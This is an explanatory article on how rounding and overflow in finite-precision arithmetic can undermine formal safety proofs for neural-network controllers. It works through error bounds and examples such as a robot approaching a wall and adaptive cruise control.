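# How finite-precision arithmetic can invalidate safety proofs for neural-network controllers

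## What does a safety proof for a neural-network controller assume about arithmetic?

A neural-network controller is a trained network whose output controls a physical machine, such as how hard a car brakes or how much thrust each rotor of a drone delivers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, reports that such controllers have become common in autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems. It argues that formal proof is needed because testing alone cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. A safety proof is a mathematical argument about the controller that covers every situation within a stated range, including those nobody thought to test.

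A safety proof holds only for the controller it describes. Most proofs about neural-network controllers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the onboard computer stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. The function it computes therefore differs from the one in the proof, usually by very little. Whether this difference affects safety depends on what the controller does, what the proof concludes and what kind of arithmetic errors occur.

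### The closed loop

A controller works in cycles. In each cycle, sensors measure the state of the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. The state might include the plant's position and speed. The network computes an action from these measurements, and the plant moves according to its equations of motion. Controller and plant form a closed loop, since each action changes the state that the controller reads next.

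*A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) gives an idea of the scale. Its network flies a drone with 15 inputs describing the state, two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and four outputs that set motor thrust. The network fits into the 50 kilobytes of memory available on the drone's microcontroller and takes 93.4 microseconds of the 137.6-microsecond control cycle.

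Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The drone network performs a little over 3,000 multiplications and about as many additions per cycle, and the result of nearly every one may need to be rounded.

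### Three kinds of proof

The least ambitious kind of proof concerns the network alone. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of such an input-output property:

x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out

The property is that whenever the input x lies in a given set, the output f(x) lies in another given set. For example, the network always brakes when the car ahead is close and the gap is shrinking. This property concerns a single evaluation of the network. It doesn't establish whether the braking is enough to avoid a collision, because it doesn't describe how the car moves.

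Reachability analysis covers the controller and the plant together. Starting from a set of initial states, a tool computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach within a fixed time, and checks that it contains no unsafe state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems, mostly of this sort. One problem concerns a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons that sets the car's acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead starts between 79 and 100 metres away and suddenly slows down. The tools have to establish whether, over the next 5 seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. A positive answer is valid only for those starting positions and those 5 seconds.

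A proof that covers only a limited time is not enough for a real cruise control, since its safety should not depend on the length of the trip. Proofs for unlimited time usually rely on an invariant, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the set contains every initial state and no unsafe state, the proof only has to show that a control cycle starting anywhere in the set stays within it. The same argument then applies to every later cycle.

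Differential dynamic logic is a formal logic for programs that mix discrete computation with motion under differential equations. It can be used to prove that a control envelope, a rule listing the permitted actions for each state, keeps a system safe for any number of cycles, whichever permitted action the controller takes. Neural networks are far too large and unstructured to reason about directly in this logic. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method that avoids this problem by linking a proved envelope to a given network.

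Their running example is again cruise control. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits zero acceleration, or some other value between full braking and full acceleration, only if distance and relative speed satisfy certain conditions. Once the envelope has its proof, a tool called ModelPlex turns it into an arithmetic formula that is true only of actions the envelope permits. What remains is to show the following for the network g:

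for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action g(x)

If that holds, the envelope's proof applies to the network for unlimited time. This condition is again an input-output property, and it is the only part of the argument that involves the network. Ordinary neural-network verifiers cannot check it directly, because they accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form, and conditions derived from physical motion are usually nonlinear. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore added a second procedure, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, passes the resulting simpler questions to an ordinary verifier, and checks any counterexample against the original conditions. They applied the combined method to eight networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. It showed that two were safe against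 intruders in level flight and found thousands of regions with unsafe advice in each of the other six.

### How a computer stores and rounds numbers

Computers store fractional numbers in two main ways. The number 0.1 illustrates both because it has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion.

Floating point is scientific notation in base 2. Each number has a significand, which holds the digits, and an exponent, which places the binary point. The common 32-bit format has an effective significand of 24 bits (Abushahla, Varam et al., 2025, *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*). The closest it can get to 0.1 is 13,421,773 × 2^-27, or about 0.1000000015.

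Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point. In a 16-bit format with 8 bits after the point, the integer n stands for n/256. Representing 0.1 exactly would require n to be 25.6. Cutting off the fraction leaves 25, which stands for about 0.0977.

In floating point, the error is relative to the size of the number. A 32-bit operation that rounds to nearest is off by at most 2^-24 of the exact result, about six parts in a hundred million, as long as the result stays within the format's normal range. This largest relative error is called the unit roundoff, written u. In fixed point, the limit on the error is the same for numbers of any size. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives this limit as 2^-π for a format with π fractional bits, assuming that the hardware cuts off the surplus digits. In the 16-bit example the limit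 is 0.0039. An error of that size hardly affects 100.1, but a value of 0.003 is cut to 0.

Besides rounding, finite-precision arithmetic can overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the format. The 16-bit format above holds numbers from −128 to just under 128. If a sum comes to 130, carefully written code clips it to the largest available value, about 127.996. Code that keeps only the lowest 16 bits stores −126 instead, which turns a strong command in one direction into a strong command in the opposite direction. Overflow is much rarer in 32-bit floating point, whose range extends to about 10^38, and results beyond that range become infinity. Conversion schemes for neural networks generally clip, and the designer has to choose the range. A wider range accommodates occasional extreme values but represents all other values in coarser steps.

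The order of operations also matters, because floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose true value is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the intermediate result 16,777,217 needs 25 bits and the format has 24, so the machine rounds it to 16,777,216 and the subtraction yields 0. The result is 1 if the subtraction comes first, or if the calculation uses 64-bit arithmetic, which has room for the extra bit.

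Each neuron adds up a list of products. In floating-point arithmetic, the network's output can depend on the order of these additions, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. Adding fixed-point numbers of a single format is integer addition, which gives the same total in any order unless the code clips intermediate sums.

### Why controllers run in low precision

More bits would make all these errors smaller but would use more energy, memory and time. The microcontrollers that Abushahla and colleagues survey often have a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a power budget measured in milliwatts, and a floating-point unit uses both chip area and power. By their figures, multiplying and accumulating with 8-bit integers uses about 20 times less energy than with 32-bit floating point, and addition can use up to 30 times less. The 8-bit integers also take up a quarter of the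 memory.

Computing time can be just as limited. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) cites limits of a few milliseconds for the inner loop of a robot arm or quadcopter and 100 microseconds for controlling plasma in a fusion reactor. Very small drones have at most a few watts of power for all their systems, while a single high-end graphics processor can draw 700 watts.

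Designers therefore quantise the network, converting its weights and computations to a format with fewer bits. *NanoCockpit* (2026) describes a typical procedure for drones: train the network in 32-bit floating point, convert it to 8-bit integers with some further training, and automatically generate C code for the drone's processor. Performance fell only marginally. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026), the network's output is also quantised. The flight controller receives two bytes, one for the probability of a collision and one for the steering rate, so the network can issue at most 256 different steering commands.

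Kresse and Lampert trained controllers in low precision from the start on five simulated movement tasks. They found that 2 or 3 bits per weight and per internal value were enough to match 32-bit networks, provided that the inputs kept between 3 and 8 bits. They counted a network as matching if its average reward fell within one standard deviation of the 32-bit average. This is impressive for typical performance, but it has little bearing on safety proofs, which concern the worst case. A 2-bit network with the same average reward may still choose quite different actions in particular states.

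### The exact network and the deployed network

So far, "the network" has referred to two different functions. The exact network is the function on real numbers, with no rounding. The deployed network is the function that the code and hardware compute, including rounding. Szász and colleagues write the exact network as f(x; θ), where θ is the weights, and the deployed one as r(x; θ, E), where E is everything about the environment that can affect the result, including the number format, the hardware, software optimisations and the order of operations.

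Even when the machine can store the input x exactly, r and f generally disagree because some weights cannot be stored exactly and intermediate results are rounded. If the order of additions varies between runs, the deployed network can give different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues then treat r as the set of all possible outputs, and a proof about the deployed network has to cover every one of them.

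All three kinds of proof normally concern f, while the plant responds to r. In *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, T S, Ghosh and Lohar criticise reachability analysis for assuming real-valued arithmetic and ignoring the fixed-point quantisation that embedded systems often use, although it allows for bounded errors from noise or inaccurate implementation. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert make the same criticism of VerSAILLE, which one of them helped develop. The plant does not round, so its equations rightly remain in real numbers. A proof about the deployed closed loop is hard partly because it has to combine a controller that moves in discrete steps with a physical system that moves continuously.

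A property can hold for the exact function and fail for the computed one. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof from the formula that SoftSign never decreases would therefore be correct for the exact function but would not apply to the C code. The discrepancy is less than a ten-millionth, and the example involves one activation function and no plant, so it doesn't show how large the error becomes across a whole network.

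The verifier is also a program that rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out early on that the verifier and the network both use floating point to approximate a real-valued computation, and that the resulting errors can invalidate the guarantee. A verifier can account for its own rounding, for example by using interval arithmetic. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the exact value stays between them. This makes the guarantee valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic. But the deployed network may use a different precision or order of additions, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that its output also lies between the bounds.

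"Sound" therefore has two meanings. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true of the exact, real-valued network, and practically sound if they are always true of what the deployed network computes. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. A true statement about the deployed network can also be false of the exact one. For example, if an output must be at least zero, rounding can raise a slightly negative value to exactly zero, so the deployed network meets the requirement although the exact network violates it.

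Such errors have already caused conventional software to fail in use. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to the 24-bit conversion of the battery's clock time, which was off by a third of a second after 100 hours of operation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket to an overflow. Software converted a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer that was too small to hold it, and both units that supplied the rocket's attitude data shut down.

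There appears to be no public account of a neural-network controller failing in the field for a comparable reason, but a related fault occurred in a deployed language model. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, by the AI company Anthropic, the company found in December 2024 that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) in a setting where the model should always choose it. The cause involved a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic that the compiler had introduced to save time.

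## How far can a computed network output be from the exact one?

For a given network, number format and range of inputs, one can calculate an upper limit on the difference between the exact output f(x) and the deployed output r(x). This limit is the error bound δ:

|r(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every input x in the range

The calculation starts with a single rounded operation and builds up to a neuron, a layer and the whole network.

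### One operation and one neuron

The standard model of floating-point arithmetic treats a rounded result as the exact result times a factor close to 1:

fl(a ∘ b) = (a ∘ b)(1 + e), with |e| ≤ u

Here ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, fl(...) is the number the machine stores, and u is the unit roundoff. The error e can differ for each operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives u as 2^-11 for 16-bit floating point, 2^-24 for 32-bit and 2^-53 for 64-bit. This error model does not hold if a result overflows. Products very close to zero also need an extra error term, at most 2^-25 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is left out of the examples below.

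A neuron mostly computes a dot product, w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ. Each product picks up one factor (1 + e) from its own multiplication and another from every addition it passes through. There are n − 1 additions, so no product goes through more than n roundings, and its relative error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1. Because 1 + u ≤ 1/(1 − u) and (1 − u)^n ≥ 1 − nu, this is no larger than

g_n = nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu is less than 1

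Adding up the errors of all the products gives the bound for the neuron:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ g_n × (|w₁x₁| + ... + |wₙxₙ|)

*TAO* (2025) derives the same kind of bound step by step for numbers added one after another. Murray notes that the dot-product bound holds for any order of additions, so it also covers parallel hardware that changes the order between runs.

Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs and the absolute values of its products add up to 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 2^-16 and the error is at most about 0.0015. In 16-bit arithmetic, nu is 1/8 and g_n is 1/7, so the error is at most about 14.

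| Floating-point format | Unit roundoff u | Error bound for this neuron | Number of inputs at which nu = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2^-11 | about 14 | 2,048 |
| 32-bit | 2^-24 | about 0.0015 | about 17 million |
| 64-bit | 2^-53 | about 3 × 10^-12 | about 9 × 10^15 |

Murray uses (1 + u)^n − 1 directly. This gives 13.3 instead of 14 and is defined for any n, but Murray finds that the resulting bounds are useless once nu reaches 1. In small controllers, nu stays well below 1. For example, a neuron with 64 inputs, like those in the drone network's second hidden layer, has a g_n of about 3% in 16-bit arithmetic.

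Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound because individual rounding errors partly cancel. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) describes the worst-case analysis as a dramatic overestimate, especially for long calculations in low precision. If rounding errors were independent and averaged zero, their total would grow roughly with the square root of n, which is 16 for this neuron, instead of with n, which is 256. A safety proof can't rely on this cancellation, because the weights and inputs determine the rounding errors, and the proof has to cover any input for which they all have the same sign.

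Programmers can reduce the worst-case error. If the code adds the 256 products in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 8 additions, and the 16-bit bound falls from 14 to 0.44. If the hardware instead keeps the products and running total in 32 bits and rounds to 16 bits once at the end, the bound is about 0.05. Each bound is valid only if the compiler and hardware do the calculation that way.

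The bound depends on the absolute values of the products, and their sum may be far smaller. If the absolute values add up to 100 but positive and negative products nearly cancel, leaving an exact sum of 1, the bound on the 16-bit error is still 14. El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, measure this cancellation with a condition number, the sum of the absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum, which is 100 in this example. They found that it varies widely between neurons in the same layer of small image classifiers, so a few neurons can account for most of the relative error.

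In some networks, the sums have no rounding error. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, within the format's exponent range, 32-bit sums are exact in any order if all the terms are whole multiples of some power of two and their absolute values add up to at most 2^24 times that power. Most of the paper's networks meet this condition because a language model wrote their weights as small integers or short binary fractions. A trained controller is unlikely to meet it, because training normally produces weights that use all the available digits.

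### From one layer to the next

Errors in one layer's outputs are errors in the next layer's inputs. Suppose that each value entering a layer is off by at most E. A neuron with weights w₁ to wₙ can turn this into an error of at most (|w₁| + ... + |wₙ|) × E. The largest such sum of absolute weights in the layer is the layer's norm, and the layer's own rounding comes on top:

error leaving the layer ≤ norm × error entering it + the layer's own rounding error

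Murray measures the error by the length of the whole error vector, so the norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. There is also a small correction because the layer's rounding also affects the error already in its input. This correction is negligible in 32-bit arithmetic for networks of the size Murray tested, but not in 16-bit. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, a 2025 work on programming languages, describes this combination of sensitivity and local rounding error as the standard form of analysis.

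A small network from Lohar (2023), in *Expanding the Horizons of Finite-Precision Analysis*, is simple enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x₁, between −10 and 10, and x₂, between −5 and 5:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 2)

y = 0.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5

Suppose the network runs in 16-bit floating point and its stored weights and inputs are the same as those in the proof. Each neuron adds two products and a constant, so each term is rounded at most three times, and g₃ is about 0.00147.

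- In the first layer, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 3 for h₁ and 4.75 for h₂. Multiplying by g₃ gives errors of at most 0.0044 and 0.0070.
- The second layer has a norm of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it passes on at most 0.3 × 0.0070 = 0.0021.
- The terms in the second layer add up to at most 1.75, so its own rounding contributes at most 0.0026.

In 16-bit arithmetic, the total is δ = 0.0047, for an output between 0.5 and 1.75. The same calculation for 32-bit arithmetic gives about 0.0000006. Bhattacharjee and colleagues track each neuron's error separately, which lowers the 16-bit total to 0.0044.

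If the proof covers the original weights but the deployed network uses weights rounded to 16 bits, each product includes one more rounding error, which raises the error bound by up to about a third. Rounding the sensor readings has a similar effect.

In this network, the second layer shrinks the error passed on by the first because the second layer's norm is below 1. Layers in trained networks often have larger norms. If each of six layers has a norm of 3, the last five can multiply an error from the first by up to 3^5, or 243.

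The activation function has so far added no rounding error, because ReLU returns either 0 or its input, and neither needs rounding. ReLU also never increases the distance between two numbers, so it cannot enlarge an existing error. It removes the error if a neuron's exact sum is so far below zero that rounding cannot make it positive, because the neuron then outputs 0 in both the exact and the computed network.

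Tanh and sigmoid map any number into a fixed range along a smooth curve. They don't enlarge the incoming error, since the slope of tanh is at most 1 and that of sigmoid at most 1/4. But the machine has to approximate them and round the result, which adds a new error in every neuron. El arar and colleagues include a separate term for this error, whereas Murray's theory excludes such functions. The floating-point standard requires exact rounding for the four basic operations and the square root, as Lohar explains, but not for tanh or sigmoid, so the size of the term depends on the software library.

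All these bounds assume that nothing overflows, which must be proved separately. For each layer, Murray checks that the largest possible sum of absolute products, plus its rounding error and the constant, stays below the format's largest number, which is 65,504 in 16-bit floating point. The values entering a layer already contain errors, so each check uses the error bound from the previous layer.

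### Fixed-point error and range

In fixed-point arithmetic, truncating a number to p fractional bits introduces an error of up to 2^-p. Additions in a single format are exact, so the errors come from multiplications and from conversions between formats.

The size of the error depends heavily on how often the code cuts off digits. If it shortens each of 256 products to 8 fractional bits before adding them, the errors can add up to 256 × 2^-8 = 1. If it adds the full-length products and shortens only the total, the error is at most 2^-8, or about 0.0039. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) recommends the single rounding for this reason. This requires a wider register for the running total, about 40 bits when the weights and inputs have 16.

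For the two-layer network, Lohar allows one error of 2^-p for each dot product and another for adding the constant. With 8 fractional bits, the first layer's error is at most 0.0078. The second layer multiplies this by 0.3 and adds another 0.0078, so δ is about 0.010. (The thesis multiplies by 0.35 in its worked example, which is the first layer's norm, although its general formula calls for the norm of the layer that the error enters.)

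This figure assumes that the weights have enough extra bits to make their own errors negligible. If the weights also had only 8 fractional bits, 0.1 would become 25/256 and 0.2 would become 51/256. With inputs of 10 and 5, these changes would shift h₁ by 0.027, more than three times the first layer's rounding error. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) includes such conversion errors in its bound for each neuron, along with errors from the products, the sum and the added constant.

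The bits before the binary point determine the range. In the example, h₂ can reach 4.75, which takes three integer bits and a sign bit. A 16-bit word then has 12 bits left for the fraction, and each extra integer bit would double the rounding error. The range must cover the computed value as well as the exact one. If an exact sum can reach 3.998 and the error can be 0.01, two integer bits are not enough, because the machine may have to store 4.008.

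If a running total overflows and wraps round to the wrong sign, later additions can wrap it back, and the final result is still correct as long as it fits the format. This works only if the code lets the total wrap, because clipping it partway through loses the information.

*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these choices with a neural-network controller for a simple model of a car. The controller has four inputs and 500 hidden neurons. The first input lies between −0.6 and 9.55, so it needs five bits for the sign and integer part. The generated code stores it in 24 bits, which leaves 19 for the fraction and limits the error of this input to about 0.000002. The two outputs have 27 bits each, eight of them for the sign and integer part.

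### Calculating the bounds automatically

Hand calculation is impractical for a network with thousands of weights. The simplest automatic method is interval arithmetic. Lohar describes analyses that use it to compute the range of each intermediate value in the program, then use that range to bound the new rounding error.

Interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a = x + 1 and b = x − 1. The difference a − b is always 2, but interval arithmetic subtracts b's interval, [−2, 0], from a's, [0, 2], and gets [0, 4]. The same problem occurs throughout a neural network, because all the neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs and the next layer adds and subtracts their outputs.

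Affine arithmetic tracks how values depend on each other. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. With x = ε, we get a = 1 + ε and b = −1 + ε, so a − b is exactly 2. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding the results keeps this form exact.

The method loses precision at ReLU. In the two-layer network, the sum z inside h₁ lies between −1 and 3, so ReLU sometimes returns z and sometimes 0. An affine form has to enclose ReLU's bent graph between two parallel straight lines. The tightest pair is 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75, and a new unknown represents the position between them. The gap of 0.75 is about 170 times the 16-bit rounding error in h₁. If an analysis calculates the possible outputs of the exact and deployed networks separately and then subtracts them, gaps like this can enter the error bound, even though ReLU hardly affects the actual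 difference between the networks.

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) analyse the two networks separately in this way. They limit the loss by handling rounding and clipping in one step, which adds one unknown instead of two, and by adding constraints that exclude impossible values. They tested the method on neural-network controllers for aircraft collision avoidance, without modelling the aircraft's motion. For the two smallest input regions, the version with constraints gave error bounds 70–85% narrower on average than a method that tracks the difference between the networks directly. For larger regions, the direct method gave narrower bounds, which fits the explanation above, since a larger region leaves more ReLUs undecided.

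Error bounds tend to be larger for deeper networks, because every layer can add new unknowns and amplify earlier errors, and the analysis combines worst cases that may never occur for the same input. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* applied affine error bounds to ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The bounds grew with the number of layers until the analysis was of no practical use. Most controllers are much shallower, so this result doesn't rule out the method for them.

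One remedy is to divide the input range into smaller pieces and take the largest bound found on any piece, though this takes more computing time. Another is to write the error as a formula and search for its maximum. *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) lists several tools that do this, including FPTaylor. In *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026), FPTaylor gave error bounds of 0.146 in 16-bit and 0.0000174 in 32-bit floating point for a conventional controller with three state variables. The ratio of these bounds is close to 8,192, the ratio of the two formats' unit roundoffs.

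### Why sensitivity does not limit rounding error

Many verification methods rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most K × d. An exact ReLU network always has one, because multiplying the norms of its layers gives a valid K. For the two-layer network, this product is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105, with distance measured as the larger of the changes in the two inputs.

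Murray points out that the deployed network has no such constant, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. In the fixed-point version with 8 fractional bits, the output moves in steps of 1/256, so two inputs on either side of a step give outputs at least 0.0039 apart, even if the inputs differ by a billionth.

The same happens in floating point. The function 1 + x has an exact slope of 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 2^-24 gives exactly 1, while the next larger input the format can store gives 1 + 2^-23. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. A machine has only finitely many inputs, so some largest ratio exists, but a constant of 17 million or more would be useless in a proof.

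A small Lipschitz constant also does not imply a small rounding error. The function (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000 equals x in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the computed result can be off by about 0.03. Adding and subtracting a larger number would increase the error without changing the Lipschitz constant.

A proof therefore needs both K and δ. For two inputs a distance d apart, the deployed outputs satisfy

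|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K × d + 2δ

When two computed outputs are compared, the error bound is added twice because each output has its own rounding error. In the 16-bit example network, if two states differ by 0.01 in each input, the exact outputs differ by at most 0.00105, but the bound for the computed outputs is about 0.0105, ten times as much. The error bound also has to hold over the whole input range, so measuring the error at a few test inputs is not enough.

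## How can a tiny error turn a proved-safe controller unsafe?

Whether rounding affects safety depends on the margin, which is how far the controller's output can move before the proved property fails. The margin usually differs from state to state. A valid proof need not leave any margin because it only has to show that some inequality holds, so a car that stops a millimetre before an obstacle meets the requirement as fully as one that stops ten metres before it.

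*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) gives the extreme example of the formula −x² ≥ x², which is true when x is 0 and false for every other value, however close to 0. The paper defines a restricted version of differential dynamic logic that excludes such claims by requiring strict inequalities (>) in conclusions and weak ones (≥) in assumptions.

This combination helps because it leaves a margin for error. If a continuous function is above zero everywhere on a closed and bounded set, its smallest value there is also above zero, so a small enough error is harmless in every state. With a weak inequality, or a set that doesn't include its boundary, the margin can be zero. Even with a strict inequality and a closed, bounded set, the margin may be smaller than the rounding error.

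### A robot that can only move forward

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert illustrate the problem with a robot driving along a corridor towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is p and its velocity towards the wall is v. The controller chooses a new velocity at least once every T seconds, and the robot must keep p ≥ 0. In the simplest version it can only move forward, at a speed of at most 10. Since it covers a distance of at most Tv before the next decision, the envelope permits any velocity that satisfies

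0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and p − Tv ≥ 0

A robot that starts a cycle with p ≥ 0 then also ends it with p ≥ 0, so this condition is an invariant. In place of a trained network, the example uses a formula that slows the robot as it approaches the wall:

v = 10 − 100/(p + 10)

With T = 1, the distance after one cycle is

p − v = p − 10p/(p + 10) = p²/(p + 10)

The next distance, p²/(p + 10), is never negative, and v always lies between 0 and 10, so the robot stays safe indefinitely. An automatic solver confirmed this. But p²/(p + 10) is also the margin for error in v, because any error in v changes the next distance by the same amount.

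| Distance p | Velocity v | Margin p²/(p + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.09 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.0909 |
| 0.1 | 0.0990 | 0.00099 |
| 0.007 | 0.0070 | 0.0000049 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert obtained an error bound of 0.00000537 for a version of the formula in 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic. The margin falls below this bound once p is less than about 0.007. If the computed velocity is then too high by the full 0.00000537, the robot hits the wall.

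The robot also gets that close very quickly. If it starts at a distance of 100 and follows the exact formula, it is 0.0062 from the wall after 15 cycles, and the next cycle should leave it at 0.0000038. More bits hardly help, because the margin near the wall is roughly p²/10. An error a billion times smaller therefore shrinks the dangerous zone only by a factor of about 32,000, and the robot enters the smaller zone just two cycles later.

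The example shows that the proof no longer applies, because each cycle of the argument relies on p ≥ 0 at the end of the previous one. It doesn't show that this code hits the wall, because the error bound is only an upper limit, and the actual error at a given distance may be smaller or may slow the robot down. If distances are in metres, any overshoot would be at most about 0.005 millimetres.

### Why braking earlier does not help

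Stopping the robot further from the wall delays the collision but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that the controller commands v = 0 whenever p is below 0.01. If an error still moves the robot forward by 0.00000537 in every cycle, the robot reaches the wall after about 1,860 cycles. It cannot back away, because the controller has no command lower than 0. This rules out a proof of safety for unlimited time, though a proof for a few hundred cycles could still succeed.

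The argument depends on errors occurring even when the command is 0. Rounding alone does not necessarily cause such errors, since fixed-point arithmetic stores 0 exactly. Code that outputs a constant 0 near the wall would stop the robot if the motor carried out commands exactly. But the error in Teuber, Lohar and Beckert's model can also represent actuator inaccuracy, and a motor may still move slightly at a command of 0.

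Allowing the robot to reverse solves the problem. If the error is at most δ, a robot at the wall can choose v = −δ. Its actual velocity then lies between −2δ and 0, so it stays still or backs away. More generally, the controller needs a velocity for which p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert proved that the envelope for a reversing robot always contains such a velocity if δ is at most half the top speed. The limit is half because the robot may end up reversing at 2δ. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the corridor must also be at least 2δT wide.

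The controller must then use the extra freedom. The formula above still gives v = 0 at the wall, so it must change too, for instance by subtracting a little from every velocity. The envelope and the controller can therefore each fail on its own, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert recommend checking the envelope first. If no permitted action can tolerate the error, retraining the network or adding bits is wasted effort.

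### Braking at exactly full force

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert found the same flaw in a published envelope, the one that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had used for adaptive cruise control. Let p be the gap to the car ahead, s the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. Under full braking the gap shrinks by another s²/(2B) before the two cars move at the same speed. The invariant requires at least that much room:

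p > 0 and p ≥ s²/(2B)

The envelope allows an action milder than full braking only if enough room to brake will remain after one more cycle. For zero relative acceleration, the condition is p − Ts > s²/(2B). Full braking needs no condition because the invariant already ensures that it is safe.

The published example uses B = 100 and T = 0.1. At a closing speed of 20, the car needs a gap of 2 to brake, and zero relative acceleration requires a gap of more than 4. If the gap is 2.0001, full braking stops the approach with 0.0001 to spare. If the brakes deliver 99.99 instead of 100, however, the car needs a gap of 2.0002 and hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 0.14. States closer to the edge of the invariant tolerate even less, so no error bound above zero works for all of them. (In metres and seconds, braking of 100 would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, but the same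 reasoning applies to any B.)

An error that makes the command stronger than −B also falls outside the proof, because the model has no braking beyond the maximum, but it would not make a collision more likely. The danger is braking that is slightly too weak, and in a real car, worn brakes or a wet road could cause that as easily as rounding.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope and proved the new version safe under a bounded error in acceleration. They reported no case in which rounding caused a crash with the original network, so the fault they demonstrated is in the envelope. The same fault may affect the backup that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had suggested. Their retrained network was safe except at gaps below 0.08 with small relative speeds, where they proposed using an emergency-braking controller. A guarantee for this controller that relied on the original invariant would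 again assume exactly full braking.

Such flaws are easy to introduce because designers want permissive envelopes, which give the network more freedom to pursue comfort or fuel efficiency. The most permissive envelope includes every state from which some action can still avoid a collision. At the edge of that set, even the strongest action may only barely avoid one.

*CESAR* (2023), which presents a method for generating envelopes automatically, has an example with a similar structure, in which a train may always brake but may accelerate only if it is far enough from the end of its permitted track. To know whether this envelope is faulty, a designer would have to check how much room it leaves when the train brakes at the last permitted moment.

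### When an error changes the action

Many controllers choose from a short list of actions instead of computing a force or speed. The network calculates a score for each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. In most states, the highest score exceeds the others by enough that rounding doesn't change the choice. Near a decision boundary, where the top two scores are equal, even a tiny error can change it. If each score can be off by up to δ, the choice can change wherever the two exact scores differ by at most 2δ.

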